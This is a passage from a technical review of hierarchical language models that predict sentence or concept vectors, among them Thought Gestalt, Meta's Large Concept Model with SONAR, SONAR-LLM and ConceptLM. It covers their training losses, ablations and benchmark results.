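TG also makes the results of deep layers available to shallow ones. In an ordinary transformer, layer 2 can use only what layer 1 computed at earlier positions, whereas in TG it can use what layer 7 computed for earlier sentences. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) illustrates the benefit with a man who takes his fishing pole and drives to "the bank". An ordinary model's deeper layers may identify this as a river bank, but its shallow layers can't use that result when they process later words. The model may then write that the bank probably has a cash machine.

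Each sentence depends on the finished vectors of the sentences before it, so TG has to process a text in order, which slows training. Mozer and colleagues argue that any model able to keep updating a state indefinitely has this problem.

### How later sentences train earlier vectors

Let $L_t$ be the token loss on sentence $t$. The vector $m_s$ doesn't affect $L_s$, because TG computes it after predicting all the words of sentence $s$. Its whole training signal comes from later sentences:

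$$g_s = \sum_{t=s+1}^{s+40} \left( \frac{\partial L_t}{\partial m_s} + \left(\frac{\partial m_t}{\partial m_s}\right)^{\!\top} g_t \right),$$

where $g_s$ is the gradient of the total loss with respect to $m_s$. The first term is there because sentence $t$ attends to $m_s$ directly. The second is there because $m_s$ also helped to form $m_t$, which still later sentences use. The sum stops early if the training passage ends.

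Suppose Anna comes back three sentences later, reaches into the vase and takes out the key. If the first sentence's vector doesn't encode the key, the model will probably give "key" a low probability, and the loss will be high. The gradient of this loss passes back through the memory to the weights that produced the vector. After training on many such examples, the model tends to store where people have hidden things.

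Training therefore favors vectors that contain information useful for predicting later text. The model can learn to store this key because hidden objects often return, without predicting that this one will, so a vector can be selective about what it stores without containing any forecast.

TG is still a better place to look for a long horizon than the strict two-level design, where each coarse state is used only for the next unit. In TG, each sentence vector receives gradients from the loss on up to 40 later sentences, or about 1,000 tokens, and it is the same vector that a researcher would probe.

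Several training choices support the memory. Passages start at 30 sentences and grow by 12 every five epochs, since early vectors contain little worth sending gradients through. Training also blanks out 15% of the tokens in the current sentence, which makes the model rely more on its memory. This is meant to prevent a problem that *UniGist* (2025), which places summary tokens at even intervals, also describes, where tokens tended to ignore the compressed earlier text after training in separate chunks.

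### Results at a small scale

The experiments are tiny by current standards. The largest models have 85 million parameters outside the embeddings, and they trained on at most 50 million tokens of Wikipedia text, over several passes. The Block Transformers of Ho and colleagues trained on 6,000 times as many tokens. The table gives perplexity on held-out text for different amounts of training text:

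| Model | 20M tokens | 30M tokens | 50M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 38.1 | 30.9 | 24.0 |
| GPT-2 with sentence markers | 36.6 | 30.3 | 23.7 |
| TG | 37.1 | 29.8 | 23.2 |
| TG with 25-token spans | 38.9 | 32.0 | 24.7 |
| TG with 75-token spans | 37.8 | 31.5 | 24.2 |
| GPT-2 with gist masking | 48.3 | 40.6 | 31.9 |

All of these models, including GPT-2, were trained from scratch on the same text. Borazjanizadeh and McClelland estimate from curves fitted to the results that GPT-2 would need either 5–8% more data or 33–42% more parameters to match TG.

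The second figure comes from smaller models, where TG had a bigger advantage. With 50 million tokens of training text, its perplexity was 13% lower than GPT-2's at 1.3 million parameters, 7% lower at 21 million and 3% lower at 85 million. Applying the same fitted exponent to the largest pair gives a figure of only about 14% more parameters, although the small dataset probably limits both models at that size. Because the advantage shrank as the models grew, it may not persist in a large model.

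The scoring also slightly favours TG, and any other model with sentence markers, because the reported perplexities leave out the markers. A full stop may end a sentence or only mark an abbreviation, and this uncertainty raises ordinary GPT-2's loss on the next word. In a model with markers, it raises the loss on the marker instead, which isn't counted.

GPT-2 with sentence markers is therefore the fairer baseline. It beat TG at 20 million tokens and was half a perplexity point behind at 50 million. The comparison may still favor TG, because after the first epoch its training gives the markers only 5% of their normal weight, which leaves more probability for the words that count toward perplexity. With full weight, TG's perplexity at 30 million tokens was 30.4, effectively a tie with the 30.3 of GPT-2 with markers if that model was also trained at full weight.

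### Cutting the gradients

The most informative ablation stops gradients from passing back through TG's memory, while the model still stores its sentence vectors and attends to them. This raised perplexity at 30 million tokens from 29.8 to 35.0, compared with 30.9 for GPT-2. No other ablation of TG's design at that scale raised it by more than 0.7. So a memory of sentence vectors is of little use unless later losses can train the vectors it stores.

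The increase is about 0.16 nats per token. Wu and colleagues' myopic training, which makes a similar cut in an ordinary GPT-2, raised the loss by 0.12 nats. The datasets differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. But a bigger effect in TG would make sense, since GPT-2 can always look up the earlier words and TG has only the sentence vectors.

The ablation doesn't show how far ahead the training signal has to come from, because it removes feedback from the next sentence as well as the other 39. It probably also leaves the sentence head untrained, so some of the damage may come from vectors that are hard to use. Another experiment could let gradients through from the next sentence only. If perplexity stayed near 29.8, the vectors would mainly be learning to support the next unit, as in the strict design. A large rise would mean that training for distant text matters, though the vectors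 might still serve that text only as a record of what came before.

Taking the sentence vector from layer 12 instead of layer 7 raised perplexity to 30.3. The increase is small, but it is consistent with the last layer being more specialized for predicting the next token.

### Why sentences beat fixed spans

Borazjanizadeh and McClelland also trained TG on spans of fixed length. Spans of 25 tokens match the average sentence length, so the model makes about as many vectors from the same text. Its perplexity at 50 million tokens was clearly worse, at 24.7 compared with 23.2 for sentences. Spans of 75 tokens narrowed the gap but still did slightly worse than plain GPT-2.

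*Think in Sentences* (2026) adds delimiters to a language model's input. Delimiters at sentence boundaries helped more than the same number at random positions. They also helped more than delimiters placed every $n$ tokens, which worked best when $n$ was close to the usual sentence length. The paper concludes that the sentence is the "natural" unit of model reasoning.

The TG result supports using sentences as units of memory, but sentence vectors need not be especially meaningful to explain it. When a fixed span ends in the middle of a sentence, the model loses direct access to the first half. It might have to continue "the keys to the old" without access to those words, even though agreement, set phrases and names all depend on exact wording. Much less depends on exact wording at a sentence boundary. Sentences could therefore perform better because their boundaries are the least harmful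 places to remove direct access to earlier text, even if sentence vectors and fixed-span vectors are equally good summaries.

One could test this by letting the fixed-span model see the last 10 or 15 tokens before each boundary. If the gap closed, missing words were the cause. A remaining gap would be better evidence that a complete sentence is easier to compress into a useful vector.

*Sentence-Anchored Gist Compression for Long-Context LLMs* (Tarasov, Goncharova and Kuznetsov, 2025) gives an example of how much the placement of boundaries can affect results. Its model compresses text at every full stop, exclamation mark or question mark. In one test, the questions had numbered labels with no full stop after them, so the model compressed each label together with the question that followed. Adding the full stops nearly doubled the model's score on the test.

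### Gist masking

The gist-masking baseline has almost the same access pattern as TG. It is an ordinary GPT-2 with an attention mask that hides all earlier sentences except their end markers, which have to serve as summaries. Its perplexity of 31.9 at 50 million tokens is far worse than that of any other model in the table.

Borazjanizadeh and McClelland attribute this to the timing of the summaries. In gist masking, layer 3 can attend to an earlier end marker only as layer 2 left it, when the summary is barely formed. In TG, every memory layer attends to a finished vector. A version of TG that put its finished vectors in front of the current sentence, instead of in a separate memory, scored 30.2 at 30 million tokens, close to the standard version's 29.8. The difference therefore seems to come from the vectors being finished, not from where the model keeps them. *Long Context In-Context Compression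 by Getting to the Gist of Gisting* (2025) also changes this timing by moving the summaries' activations down one layer before later tokens use them.

### The father–son test

Language models often learn a relation in only one direction. To test for this, Borazjanizadeh and McClelland gave their models a sentence such as "The son of Michael is John." followed by "The father of John is". The right answer is Michael, but a model that copies the pattern of the first sentence will answer John.

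The margin here is the log probability of the right name minus that of the wrong one. As TG's training text grew from 12 to 50 million tokens, its margin rose from about −2.5 to −1.1, so the wrong name went from about 12 times as likely as the right one to about three times as likely. GPT-2's margin worsened up to 30 million tokens and then recovered slightly. The original GPT-2, trained on far more text, still gave the wrong name a much higher probability, while the much larger Mistral-7B gave the right name the higher probability.

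TG improved but still failed the test. It may have improved partly because it is worse at copying, since it receives the first sentence only as a vector. When the second sentence repeated the first ("The son of Michael is"), GPT-2 gave the right answer a higher probability than TG did. On the test, giving less probability to the copied name leaves more for the right one, even if TG represents the relation no better. The test measures how abstractly TG stores a sentence it has already read, and doesn't measure any horizon.

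### Larger models with other designs

No one seems to have published a larger replication of TG. Several larger models do learn sentence or chunk states from token loss alone, and their results are less encouraging.

The closest is GPTHF (Gu, Belcak and Wattenhofer, 2025, *Text Compression for Efficient Language Generation*), which was trained on 10 billion tokens, 200 times as many as TG. Its lower layers compress each sentence separately, and its upper layers attend only to the resulting vectors. The larger version, with 454 million parameters, had a perplexity about 5 points higher than an ordinary transformer of the same size, and roughly the same as one with half as many layers. In a comparison without key-value caches, it needed up to ten times less computation to generate text. But GPTHF also compresses the unfinished current sentence into a single vector before the upper layers process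 it, and its sentence vectors contain nothing from earlier sentences, so its poor predictions don't show that TG would fail at this scale.

Tarasov and colleagues started from a trained model, Llama-3.2-3B, and fine-tuned it on about 4 billion tokens. They put one or more summary tokens after each sentence and hid the sentence's own words from later text. The scores below come from reduced tests with 100 examples per task:

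| Summary tokens per sentence | Exact recall | Learning from examples in the prompt | Questions about long texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100 | 68.2 | 37.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 28.2 | 36.5 |
| 2 | 30 | 67.4 | 31.8 |
| 4 | 90 | 69.6 | 32.0 |
| 8 | 95 | 63.0 | 34.5 |

With one summary token, the model could still answer questions about long texts almost as well as before, but it lost nearly all exact recall. A summary token can also hold more information than a TG vector, because it stores a separate key and value in every layer.

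*Controllably Efficient Language Models* (Prakash, Puli and Ranganath, 2025) reports a similar loss of detail with fixed chunks. The model, which has nearly a billion parameters and was trained on 15 billion tokens, compresses each chunk into one vector. It found a number hidden in a text of about 4,000 tokens 96% of the time with four-token chunks, but 31% of the time with 32-token chunks, which are a little longer than TG's average sentence. Its average score on short-text benchmarks still rose with the longer chunks, from 43.9% to 45.1%.

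Vectors learned only from the next-token loss seem to keep what is often useful and drop the rest. In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) trained models that compress each chunk of 256 tokens into a single vector, then tested whether they could use the vectors to copy a passage. A model trained only on next-token prediction got 43.7% of the copied tokens right, hardly more than the 43.2% it scored on ordinary text without copying. Adding a copying loss raised copying accuracy to 86.1% and lowered next-token accuracy by only about one percentage point, so the vectors could hold much more of the text than the next-token loss alone had made them keep.

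These chunks are ten times as long as TG's sentences, so TG probably keeps a larger share of each sentence. But if a researcher can't find a detail in a sentence vector, the most likely explanation is that the detail rarely helped later predictions. This doesn't show that the model replaced the detail with something more abstract.

### Memory of the past or guidance for the future

TG computes each sentence vector only from the finished sentence and the memory of earlier ones. The vector can still contain inferences about what comes next, and training favors them if they improve prediction. But storing them is less necessary in TG than in a model like MEGABYTE, which has a small fine decoder, because TG's full 12-layer network processes the memory again with every new sentence. The vector can record that Anna hid the key, and the network can infer what is likely to follow when it processes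 the next sentence.

A large and useful memory isn't evidence of planning either. *Recursive memory for prediction and generation* (Feng and Meng, 2026) proves that a fixed-size state can need far more memory to stay accurate as new tokens arrive than to predict the future at one moment. One example is the number of ones among the last $n$ bits. Storing this count takes only about $\log_2 n$ bits, but updating it exactly requires knowing whether the bit about to leave the window is a one, and therefore remembering the bits themselves. Much of what a model stores may likewise be there to keep its state up to date.

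TG makes it possible to replace one state while forcing the model to write the original next unit, a control that the strict two-level design rules out. Later sentences can still change, because they attend to the replaced vector directly. But a change alone would not favour the plan account, because memory would also produce one. If the new vector records that Anna hid a ring, later sentences will mention a ring.

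The replacement would have to change something that the text hasn't yet stated. In a mystery, for example, the clues might point to the gardener before any sentence names the culprit. A researcher could try to find a direction in the vectors that corresponds to the eventual culprit and shift it from the gardener to the cook. If the story then builds towards the cook, while the model still gives the original answers to questions about the clues, the vector influenced later content and didn't just record earlier text. A model trained on 50 million tokens almost certainly can't write such a story, so this experiment would need a much larger TG or much simpler text.

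## Training the coarse level to predict the next sentence or concept

Unlike Thought Gestalt, some models train the coarse level directly to predict a vector for the next unit. The best-known example is Meta's Large Concept Model (LCM) of December 2024. (The Dynamic Large Concept Models described earlier have a similar name but a different objective.) Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues (2024) observe in *Large Concept Models* that a researcher preparing a talk usually outlines a flow of ideas and leaves the wording for later. They wanted a language model to work in a similar way, and treated each sentence as one idea, or "concept".

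### Sentence vectors from SONAR

The LCM takes its sentence vectors from SONAR, a pair of networks that Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot introduced in *SONAR* (2023). The encoder turns a sentence in any of 200 languages into 1,024 numbers, and the decoder turns those numbers into a sentence in any of the same languages. Both networks started from an ordinary translation model. That model's decoder can attend to a separate vector for each source token, while SONAR's decoder receives only the average of those vectors.

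Duquenne and colleagues trained SONAR with three losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{translation}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{distance}} + 0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{denoising}}.$$

The first rewards correct translations, the second pulls the vectors of a sentence and its translation together, and the third rewards restoring a sentence from a corrupted copy. The small weight on the third is deliberate. When Duquenne and colleagues gave plain copying the same weight as translation, the decoder restored sentences almost word for word, scoring 94.6 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures overlap in short word sequences. But the vectors were poor at matching translations. In a test with decoys that differed from the right sentence in a name, a number or a cause, the nearest vector was wrong 65.7% of the time. The final version of SONAR had an error rate of 15.2% and a BLEU score of 41.7, averaged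 over all the languages. In one English example, the decoder replaced "cautioned" with "warned" and "early days" with "early stages".

The LCM adds a transformer between the two halves of SONAR:

1. SaT Capped, the splitter that Thought Gestalt also uses, cuts the text into sentences.
2. The SONAR encoder turns each sentence into a vector.
3. The transformer reads these vectors and outputs one for the next sentence.
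4. The SONAR decoder writes the sentence from that vector alone.

Training updates only the transformer and leaves SONAR frozen. Because the transformer's inputs and outputs lie in the same space, it can take its own prediction as the next input and produce vectors for several sentences before the decoder writes any of them. In the strict two-level design, the coarse model can't take its next step until the words of the current block have been generated.

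SONAR gives the LCM a good deal of abstraction from the start, since a sentence's vector depends little on its language. Barrault and colleagues trained an LCM only on English, then tested it on summarizing news in 42 languages. On the six of these that Llama-3.1-8B-IT officially supports, the LCM scored slightly higher than Llama on average (20.2 against 19.7 on ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference text). The ability to summarize in languages it wasn't trained on comes from SONAR, so it isn't evidence that the coarse model looks ahead.

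SONAR also limits how far ahead the LCM's training target reaches. It encodes each sentence separately, so a perfect prediction of the next vector would contain only the next sentence's content and whatever that implies about the sentence after it.

### Squared error and the average sentence

The simplest version, Base-LCM, learns to minimize the squared distance between its prediction and the true vector:

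$$\hat{x}_n = f(x_1, \dots, x_{n-1}), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_n \lVert \hat{x}_n - x_n \rVert^2.$$

Suppose a story has reached "The last train had left." Half of the time it continues with "She called a taxi.", whose vector is $a$, and half of the time with "She slept on a bench.", whose vector is $b$. The expected loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{x} - a \rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{x} - b \rVert^2 = \left\lVert \hat{x} - \frac{a+b}{2} \right\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{4}\lVert a - b \rVert^2.$$

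The last term doesn't depend on the prediction, so the best output is the midpoint between $a$ and $b$. A model that always predicts the taxi has an expected loss of $\frac{1}{2}\lVert a - b \rVert^2$, twice the loss at the midpoint, even though the taxi is a sensible continuation. With more than two possible continuations, the best output is the average of their vectors, weighted by probability.

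This average might not mean anything. The decoder might turn it into a mixture of the two sentences, a bland remark or something unrelated. The average may still be informative, since it can keep what the likely continuations have in common, such as the woman and the late hour. But many pairs of sentences have the same midpoint, so the average doesn't identify the two alternatives or select one to continue the story.

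Barrault and colleagues compared Base-LCM with four other versions, each with about 1.6 billion parameters. The first three measures below are for web text. "Distance" is the squared distance from the predicted vector to the true one, and "distance after decoding" is the same measure after SONAR has decoded the predicted vector into a sentence and encoded it again. "Relevance" is how much more predictable the predicted sentence is to GPT-2 when its input also includes the ten sentences before it. The last column is an automatic coherence score, from 0 to 1, for stories that the models wrote after fine-tuning.

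| Model | Distance | Distance after decoding | Relevance | Story coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-LCM | 0.204 | 0.261 | −0.105 | 0.482 |
| One-Tower diffusion | 0.279 | 0.273 | 1.110 | 0.968 |
| Two-Tower diffusion | 0.265 | 0.261 | 1.134 | 0.938 |
| Quantized, continuous target | 0.279 | 0.283 | 0.715 | 0.847 |
| Quantized, discrete target | 0.270 | 0.282 | 0.359 | 0.704 |

Base-LCM's predictions were the closest to the true vectors, as expected from its loss, but it lost this advantage once the decoder turned them into sentences. Those sentences also had almost no connection to the preceding text. Barrault and colleagues suggest that averaging explains these results. The increase in distance from 0.204 to 0.261 after decoding supports this, because if a predicted vector lies between real sentences, the decoder has to move to one of them.

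### Drawing one sentence from many

Diffusion, the method behind many image generators, lets a model draw one continuation at random. During training, the LCM receives a noisy version of the next sentence's vector,

$$x^{(t)} = \alpha_t x + \sigma_t \epsilon, \qquad \alpha_t^2 + \sigma_t^2 = 1,$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise and the share of noise grows with $t$. The model learns to recover $x$ from $x^{(t)}$ and the preceding sentences. To generate a sentence, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise in about 40 steps.

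The loss is again a squared error, so at each step the model's best guess is still an average, $wa + (1-w)b$. But the weight $w$ now depends on the noisy vector:

$$\log\frac{w}{1-w} = \frac{\alpha_t}{\sigma_t^2}\,(a-b)\cdot\left(x^{(t)} - \alpha_t\,\frac{a+b}{2}\right).$$

At the start $\alpha_t = 0$, so $w = 0.5$ and the guess is the midpoint. The random starting point moves the process slightly towards one sentence, and the factor $\alpha_t/\sigma_t^2$ grows as the noise shrinks. For example, if $a = 1$ and $b = -1$ are points on a line, a noisy value of 0.5 gives $w = 0.80$ when half of the variance is noise and more than 0.999 when a tenth of it is. The process therefore ends at either the taxi or the bench, and a different starting point may lead to the other sentence.

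One-Tower uses a single transformer to read the context and remove the noise. Two-Tower splits this between a 5-layer "contextualizer", which reads the earlier sentences, and a 13-layer "denoiser", which attends to the contextualizer's output. The split matters for reading out a plan because the contextualizer's output has to support every plausible next sentence, while the denoised vector represents the one the model sampled.

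The quantized versions replace the noise with a series of choices from fixed lists, called codebooks. The first codebook supplies a rough approximation of the sentence vector, the second approximates the remaining error, and so on through 64 codebooks of 8,192 entries each. One version predicts the next entry much as an ordinary language model predicts the next token, while the other predicts the remaining error as a continuous vector and then chooses a nearby entry. Each choice narrows down the possible sentences, so these models can also select one. But SONAR's vectors are hard to quantize. With 64 codebooks, the original decoder's reconstructions reached only about 70% of the BLEU score it achieves with unquantized vectors.

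A comparison of noise levels within Two-Tower further supports the averaging explanation. When Barrault and colleagues concentrated training on a narrow range of noise, the average distance between the predictions and the true vectors was 0.252, compared with 0.307 for a wide range. But with the wide range, the true next sentence was closer to the prediction than 80.3% of the other sentences in the batch were, compared with 70.6% for the narrow range. As with Base-LCM, the model with the smaller average distance was worse at picking out the right sentence.

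The relevance scores somewhat overstate the diffusion models' quality, because a sentence can be relevant by repeating what came before. On web text, the models' predicted vectors were more than twice as similar to the closest earlier sentence as the real next sentence was. Increasing a setting that strengthens the context's influence raised both relevance and paraphrasing. A 1.4-billion-parameter token model trained on the same data wrote slightly more coherent stories than the diffusion models, with a coherence score of 0.984.

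Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, use a loss that leads to a full distribution without repeated denoising. Their model, CALM, compresses every four tokens into a vector. The coarse model's output goes to a small network that draws random candidates for the next vector, and training maximizes the energy score

$$S = \mathbb{E}\lVert x' - x'' \rVert - 2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert x - y \rVert,$$

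where $x$, $x'$ and $x''$ are independent draws and $y$ is the true vector. The first term rewards variety and the second rewards closeness to the truth. Let $D$ be the distance between $a$ and $b$. A model that always outputs the midpoint has an expected score of $-D$, and so does one that always outputs $a$. A model that draws $a$ and $b$ equally often scores $D/2 - D = -D/2$, which is the best possible result. CALM performed about as well as strong token models for less computation, but its vectors encode exact wording. It therefore learns a distribution over strings of four tokens, which need not be organized by meaning.

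### The 7-billion-parameter model

Barrault and colleagues chose Two-Tower for a larger model with 7 billion parameters. They report training it on 2.7 trillion tokens in the paper but 7.7 trillion in the abstract on Meta's website. The lower figure fits better with the 142.4 billion sentences they also report, since it implies an average of 19 tokens per sentence instead of 54.

The comparison with token models is now mainly of historical interest, because all of those models date from 2024 or earlier. CNN DailyMail and XSum are collections of news articles with summaries. In the expansion task, the models wrote a long text from a summary. Trained classifiers scored fluency and coverage (whether a summary captures the main ideas of its source).

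| Task | Text by | ROUGE-L | Fluency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, CNN DailyMail | Humans | – | 0.850 | 0.586 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B-IT | 34.97 | 0.973 | 0.692 |
| | LCM | 36.47 | 0.767 | 0.459 |
| Summaries, XSum | Humans | – | 0.987 | 0.418 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B-IT | 20.35 | 0.941 | 0.658 |
| | LCM | 23.71 | 0.683 | 0.284 |
| Expansion, CNN DailyMail | Llama-3.1-8B-IT | 37.76 | 0.844 | – |
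| | LCM | 30.85 | 0.474 | – |
| Expansion, XSum | Llama-3.1-8B-IT | 28.84 | 0.898 | – |
| | LCM | 23.82 | 0.603 | – |

On ordinary summaries, the LCM's wording overlapped more with the human references than Llama's did (measured by ROUGE-L), and it copied fewer phrases from the source. But its summaries were less fluent and left out more of the main ideas. Barrault and colleagues suspect that the classifiers are biased towards text from token models, since human summaries also score below Llama's on several measures. Such a bias could explain only part of the gap, because the LCM also scored below the human summaries on fluency and coverage of the main ideas in both datasets, and the human summaries scored above Llama's on fluency in XSum. On documents of about 5,000 words, the LCM fell behind Llama in ROUGE-L too, scoring 26.9 for the shortest summaries compared with Llama's 37.7.

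Expansion is closer to the purpose of the LCM, because the model has to decide what a long text should contain. The LCM did worse than the token models overall, although it beat Gemma-7B-IT on XSum. The low ROUGE-L scores aren't decisive, since a good expansion doesn't have to match the original article. The low fluency scores are harder to excuse. None of these measures tests planning directly, and weak sentences could hide a sensible sequence of ideas. But the results give no sign that predicting sentence vectors made the model better at organizing long texts. (Barrault and colleagues also tried adding explicit plan vectors.)

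### Fragile vectors

Squared error treats distance between vectors as a measure of difference in meaning. Barrault and colleagues found that SONAR often violates this assumption, because a small change to a vector can drastically alter the decoded sentence. They call such vectors fragile. To measure fragility, they mixed a sentence's vector $x$ with random noise and decoded the result. Leaving out a rescaling step, the definition is

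$$\text{fragility}(s) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{v,\epsilon}\Big[\text{score}\big(s,\ \text{decode}(\sqrt{1-v}\,x + \sqrt{v}\,\epsilon)\big)\Big],$$

where $s$ is the original sentence, $v$ is the share of noise, drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and the score measures how similar the two texts are. One version of the score used BLEU and another used an unrelated sentence encoder, which is more tolerant of paraphrase.

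In tests on 50 million pieces of text, the same amount of noise harmed some much more than others. Long sentences were more fragile than short ones, and short technical phrases were more fragile than everyday phrases of similar length. The most fragile 5% consisted mainly of links, references, identification codes and numbers. The fragility measure averages over heavy as well as light noise, so a high value doesn't prove that a tiny change alters the meaning.

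Fragility also depends on the decoder. After Barrault and colleagues fine-tuned SONAR's decoder on noisy vectors, its output changed much more slowly as the noise increased. With clean vectors, its BLEU score for reconstructing web text rose from 75.7 to 87.5. CALM's first autoencoder could recover four tokens from 10 numbers with more than 99.9% accuracy, but slight errors in the numbers produced unrelated text. Shao and colleagues also added noise during training, and they increased the vector to 128 numbers. These changes preserved the accuracy and made the vectors usable for prediction.

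A short distance in SONAR's space is therefore weak evidence that two vectors express the same idea. The model's prediction may be close to the true vector and still decode into a sentence with the wrong number or name. Larger distances are hard to interpret too, because SONAR's training brings together sentences with the same meaning but doesn't guarantee any particular distance between loosely related ones. "She called a taxi." and "She slept on a bench." both follow naturally from the missed train, but SONAR's training gives no particular reason to expect their vectors to be close. When comparing a coarse state with a SONAR vector, it is therefore useful to decode both and compare the texts as well.

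Meta's successor to SONAR, OmniSONAR, addresses part of this problem. Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026), in *Omnilingual SONAR*, added a contrastive loss, which pulls matching sentences together and pushes others, including artificial near-matches, apart. Across the original 200 languages, this halved the best earlier models' error rate in finding translations. It should also make distance a better guide to small differences in meaning. But the training pairs are translations, not consecutive sentences, so the new space is no more likely to place ideas together because one tends to follow the other.

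### Taking the loss from the decoded words

SONAR-LLM, which Dragunov, Rahmatullaev and colleagues introduced in *SONAR-LLM* (2025) in August of that year, keeps the sentence vectors but drops distance from the loss. The transformer predicts a vector $\hat{e}_t$ for the next sentence and passes it to SONAR's frozen decoder. The loss is the decoder's ordinary token loss on the true sentence $s_t$:

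$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \sum_i \log p(s_{t,i} \mid \hat{e}_t, s_{t,1}, \dots, s_{t,i-1}).$$

Gradients pass through the decoder without changing it, so training adjusts only the transformer that produced $\hat{e}_t$.

If the taxi and the bench are equally likely, the best vector is one that leads the decoder to give each sentence a probability of one half. The expected loss is then $\log 2$, or about 0.69 nats. A vector that gives the taxi 99% and the bench 1% has an expected loss of 2.31 nats. The uncertainty does not harm the text, because the coarse state only narrows down the options and the fine decoder chooses between them as it writes. Once it has chosen "called" over "slept", the rest of the sentence can follow from that word. It is unclear how well SONAR's decoder can do this, since it was trained to write one particular sentence from each vector.

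The loss also doesn't require $\hat{e}_t$ to resemble the vector of any real sentence. $\hat{e}_t$ only has to work as an input to the decoder, so two distant vectors are equally good if the decoder writes the same words from both. Calling these predicted vectors "sentence embeddings" may therefore imply more about their meaning than the training ensures.

Dragunov and colleagues trained several models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had GPT-4o grade the stories they wrote. The table shows the largest models, which have the same depth and width as a 900-million-parameter token model, except for the diffusion model, which follows Two-Tower:

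| Model | Grammar | Coherence | Plot | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token model | 9.1 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| SONAR-LLM | 7.1 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Diffusion LCM | 3.9 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| Squared-error LCM | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 3.0 |

SONAR-LLM clearly beat both kinds of LCM. The diffusion LCM did much worse in this comparison than larger versions did in Barrault and colleagues' own story test, so diffusion might work especially poorly in small models.

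SONAR-LLM came much closer to the token model when writing a single sentence. Given the first two sentences of a story, both models wrote third sentences that matched the original equally well, with a ROUGE-L score of 39.4. SONAR-LLM did worse than the token model when it had to continue for a whole story. This may be because small errors accumulate from sentence to sentence, or because the vectors hold enough information to predict the next sentence but not enough to continue the plot.

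In another experiment, with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, Dragunov and colleagues also trained the decoder, which had previously been frozen. Token loss fell by more than 10%, and accuracy at finding numbers hidden in a long text rose from 21.6% to 41%, but summaries did not improve. The frozen decoder had apparently been losing exact details more than general content.

### Four tokens as a concept

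Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models*, apply the idea to much shorter units. Their model, ConceptLM, is an ordinary transformer with a small coarse model added:

1. The model averages its internal vectors over each group of four tokens. Each average is a "concept".
2. It cuts the average into segments and keeps a learned codebook for each. The version with 160 million parameters has 12 segments of 64 numbers, with 64 codebook entries per segment.
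3. A two-layer coarse model reads the earlier averages. For each segment of the next concept, it assigns a weight $w_n$ to each codebook entry $e_n$ and outputs the weighted sum $\sum_n w_n e_n$.
4. The model joins the segments into one vector, $\hat{c}$, and adds it to the vectors of the individual tokens. The remaining layers then predict the next token as usual.

The training loss has three parts:

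$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{token}} + \lVert \hat{c} - c \rVert^2 + \mathcal{L}_{\text{codebook}},$$

where $c$ is the true average and the last part keeps the codebook entries close to the averages that occur in practice.

The model predicts a mixture of codebook entries rather than choosing one, although the paper's title refers to a discrete space. The squared error compares this mixture with a continuous vector, so if two concepts are equally likely, the best output is again their midpoint, or the closest mixture to it. The codebooks do restrict predictions to combinations of known entries, and the *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026), on a larger successor, prefers them to plain regression for this reason. However, these combinations include the midpoint between two entries.

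Averaging does less damage in ConceptLM than in Base-LCM because ConceptLM's fine decoder can attend to all earlier tokens and predicts the tokens itself. The predicted concept gives the decoder extra information about the next four tokens.

These concepts are also not very abstract. In the main GPT-2 experiments, the coarse model comes before the first transformer layer, so a concept is the average of four token embeddings and mostly records which tokens occurred. In the other main experiments, the coarse model comes after the first layer. The codebooks don't force the model to group different wordings together. Their twelve segments of 64 entries each allow $64^{12}$, or about $4.7 \times 10^{21}$, combinations, which is more than the roughly $6.3 \times 10^{18}$ possible four-token strings in a vocabulary of 50,000.

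Most of ConceptLM's advantage seems to come from the added coarse level and little from predicting concepts, although Liu and colleagues write that the model "implicitly implements planning before generation". At 1.5 billion parameters, ConceptLM averaged 45.1% on nine benchmarks, compared with 45.0% for ContextLM, which has a similar coarse level but no explicit concept loss, and 43.5% for an ordinary model with as many parameters. In a smaller ablation, removing both the concept and the codebook losses left perplexity on OpenWebText at 12.64 and lowered average accuracy from 40.3% to 39.6%. When Liu and colleagues added a coarse level to Llama-3.1-8B and continued training, the model scored 47.6%, compared with 47.5% for the original model after the same extra training.

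NCP-ArchPreview, from September 2026, tests the approach at a much larger scale, with 8.9 billion parameters and 5.73 trillion training tokens. It forms its concepts after 16 layers, so they may well be more abstract. The model reached the final training loss of OLMo-3-7B, an ordinary model, after 51.3% of the tokens, and ended 2.45 points ahead on average across a set of benchmarks. Part of this lead comes from its larger size. The gain was smaller but still useful against an ordinary model of equal size, whose loss it nearly matched with 85% of the computation.

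When the NCP-ArchPreview team gave the model's concepts to a small model that drafts tokens for it, the average number of drafted tokens accepted in a row rose by 4.17%. The concepts therefore contain a little usable information about upcoming text that the drafter lacked.

### The Block Transformer's failed losses

Ho and colleagues wanted the Block Transformer's coarse model to predict the embedding of the next block. If the predictions were accurate, the coarse model could run ahead of the fine decoder, which could then write many blocks in parallel. They tried a squared-error loss and a contrastive loss, and report that both failed, but give no figures. They also point out that errors would build up from block to block, because the model can't round a predicted block embedding to the nearest valid one as it can with a token.

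The averaging problem probably explains part of why squared error failed. The target was four concatenated token embeddings, so the average of two plausible blocks would blend unrelated tokens at each position. A contrastive loss doesn't have to produce an average, so there is probably another cause. Without a bypass, the coarse state has to carry everything the fine decoder needs from earlier text, and requiring it to also resemble or identify the next block leaves less room for that information. ConceptLM avoids this conflict because its decoder can still attend to the earlier tokens.

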